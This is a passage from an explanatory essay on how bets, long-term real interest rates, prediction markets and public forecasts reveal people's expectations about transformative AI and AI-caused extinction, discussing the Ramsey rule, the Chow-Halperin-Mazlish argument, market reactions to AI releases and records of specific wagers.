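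Without a locked account, the optimist has to allow for the pessimist defaulting. If Grilo could earn 5% a year elsewhere, he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000, and he expected 90%. A stronger belief in doom can make default more likely, because it gives people less reason to save for a debt or protect their reputations. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 with others, but had heard that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. MacAskill, Moll and the others rely on one another's reputations for payments as large as $100,000.

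People are less likely to default on small bets, but small bets reveal less about what they believe. One of Caplan's readers complained that Caplan and Yudkowsky were signalling their sincerity with sums that were trivial over 13 years. Publicity can easily be worth more than $100 to either side, and a person who bets for publicity may accept odds that their beliefs don't justify. Manheim said his bet was close to fair by his own estimate and that he had made it mostly to put his views on record. Readers replied that bets are more informative when both people expect a clear profit.

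A refusal is also hard to interpret. In the discussion of *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo says he has made similar offers to prominent people who worry about AI, without success. They might doubt their own timelines, or they might have better uses for the money or cheaper ways to borrow.

Bettors can dispute who won even when the question is simple. On the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explains that the main confusion was over the deadline, because he and Yudkowsky had given it at different times as "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO". To prevent such disputes, the bettors on explosive growth measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count, and exclude AI systems from the population even if official statistics someday include them. If growth comes out between 14.5% and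 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate. Karnofsky simply let his opponent, Caplan, judge the result.

### What interest rates imply

Lenders and borrowers make something like the advance-payment bet every day. A lender pays now and gets the money back only if the world is still there. In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone can therefore use long-term interest rates to estimate when investors expect transformative AI, which they defined as AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Their starting point is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

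> r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save. Lenders become scarce in both cases, so interest rates rise whether AI goes well or badly. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

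Chow and his co-authors then allowed for uncertainty about dates. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

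The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were giving very little probability to transformative AI within ten years. Anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising. If rates rose by three points, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and a trader who had bet against it would make a large profit. But the trader profits only if other investors notice what is coming early enough for rates to rise before the catastrophe. If AI killed everyone overnight, the trader would never collect, but a borrower would already have spent the money.

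Rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought this rate ruled out a strong expectation of 30% growth soon, but he would find it hard to detect an expectation of 5% growth. By November 23, the rate was 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

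AI probably doesn't explain the whole rise of 1.6 points since 2022, but if it did, the model would put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 somewhere between 20% and 45%. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the rise of about one point since 2020 in the natural real rate, the level expected once temporary disturbances have passed. That rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy explained none of it. The data end in 2025, so they can't explain the increase during 2026, when investors were also expecting the Federal Reserve to raise rates.

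*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found a similar pattern around 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their AGI date earlier. Under the Ramsey rule, news that AGI is closer should have raised yields.

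In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, yields could have fallen because investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or because they cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Other economists suggest that yields could fall even if investors expect more growth, because the gains may go to rich people who save most of their income or because higher tax revenue may make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields mean investors expect less growth.

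The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed in theory. Decker (2025) argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that AI could create new products so good that people would save more now to buy them later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) accept this exception in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They add that rates could fall if AI made future incomes much less certain, because people would save as a precaution. They also say that growth might not affect rates if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. None of these exceptions stops a rising risk of extinction from pushing rates up.

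*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) strengthens the original argument. If people expect their share of AI labour to depend on their wealth when transformative AI arrives, competition for wealth would push one-year interest rates to 10–16% beforehand. Actual rates are far lower, so on this model investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

Interest rates are much less informative about P(doom). In the Ramsey rule, the annual hazard is added to the interest rate roughly point for point. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is about 1.05% a year if the hazard is constant, so it would add about one percentage point to the ten-year real rate, which was 2.78% in November. Nobody knows the other components of the rate precisely enough to tell whether it includes that point. Low rates are good evidence that few investors expect 30% growth or near-certain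 extinction within a few years, but they can't be used to distinguish a P(doom) of 10% within a decade from one of 1%.

### Prediction markets and unpaid forecasts

A prediction market covers a narrower question than the bond market. Traders buy a share that pays $1 if an event happens, and people commonly read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. For distant dates, this reading can be badly wrong, because traders could earn interest elsewhere while they wait.

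Suppose a trader gives an event a 60% chance of happening by a deadline four years away, and could earn 5% a year on the money elsewhere. A "yes" share is worth 60 cents in four years, or 49 cents today. A "no" share is worth 40 cents in four years, or 33 cents today, so the trader would buy one only if the price of "yes" were above 67 cents. The trader therefore won't trade at any "yes" price between 49 and 67 cents, even if 60% is the right probability.

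Expecting doom distorts the price further. Suppose every trader gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and thinks half of those arrivals would immediately kill everyone. Traders care only about the 80% of cases in which someone survives to collect. AGI arrives in a quarter of those, so the market price, ignoring interest, would be 25 cents on the dollar, not 40. A bet on extinction would trade at zero, however likely traders thought extinction was.

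Manifold, the site that hosted the Olympiad market, uses play money, which removes most of the financial incentive, but traders still have to tie up their balances. One trader who commented on Christiano's post had pushed the price from 58% down to 40% and called it a steal, but complained that the play money would be stuck for years. Even 40% proved a better forecast than either man's, since it was five times Christiano's 8% probability of a yes and 2.5 times Yudkowsky's 16%.

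Unpaid forecasts tie up no money, and a forecaster can give probabilities for a whole range of dates, including dates after a possible catastrophe. Like bets, they need a clear question. In a January 2026 comment on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a reader objected to using Metaculus's definition of AGI for a bet. The reader argued that a system that clearly isn't general might meet every condition, which would favour people with short timelines. The question might also be too ambiguous ever to resolve, and that would favour people with long timelines.

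People who make public predictions without betting on them can also face few consequences for being wrong, unless somebody keeps a record. *2025 in AI predictions* keeps one for forecasts about 2025. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false. Gary Marcus had publicly challenged Musk on a similar claim, and Marcus writes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Being willing to bet doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that a form of AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, and was wrong.

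Another forecaster on the list gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did. A sceptic who had said 2% would have given that outcome a 98% chance, against the forecaster's 40%, so the result favours the sceptic by about 2.5 to 1. Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude, less than eleven months after the deadline. A bet on 2025 would have lost just the same if the proof had come fifty years late, whereas a forecaster who gave a curve running to 2030 would have earned credit for the probability it put on 2026.
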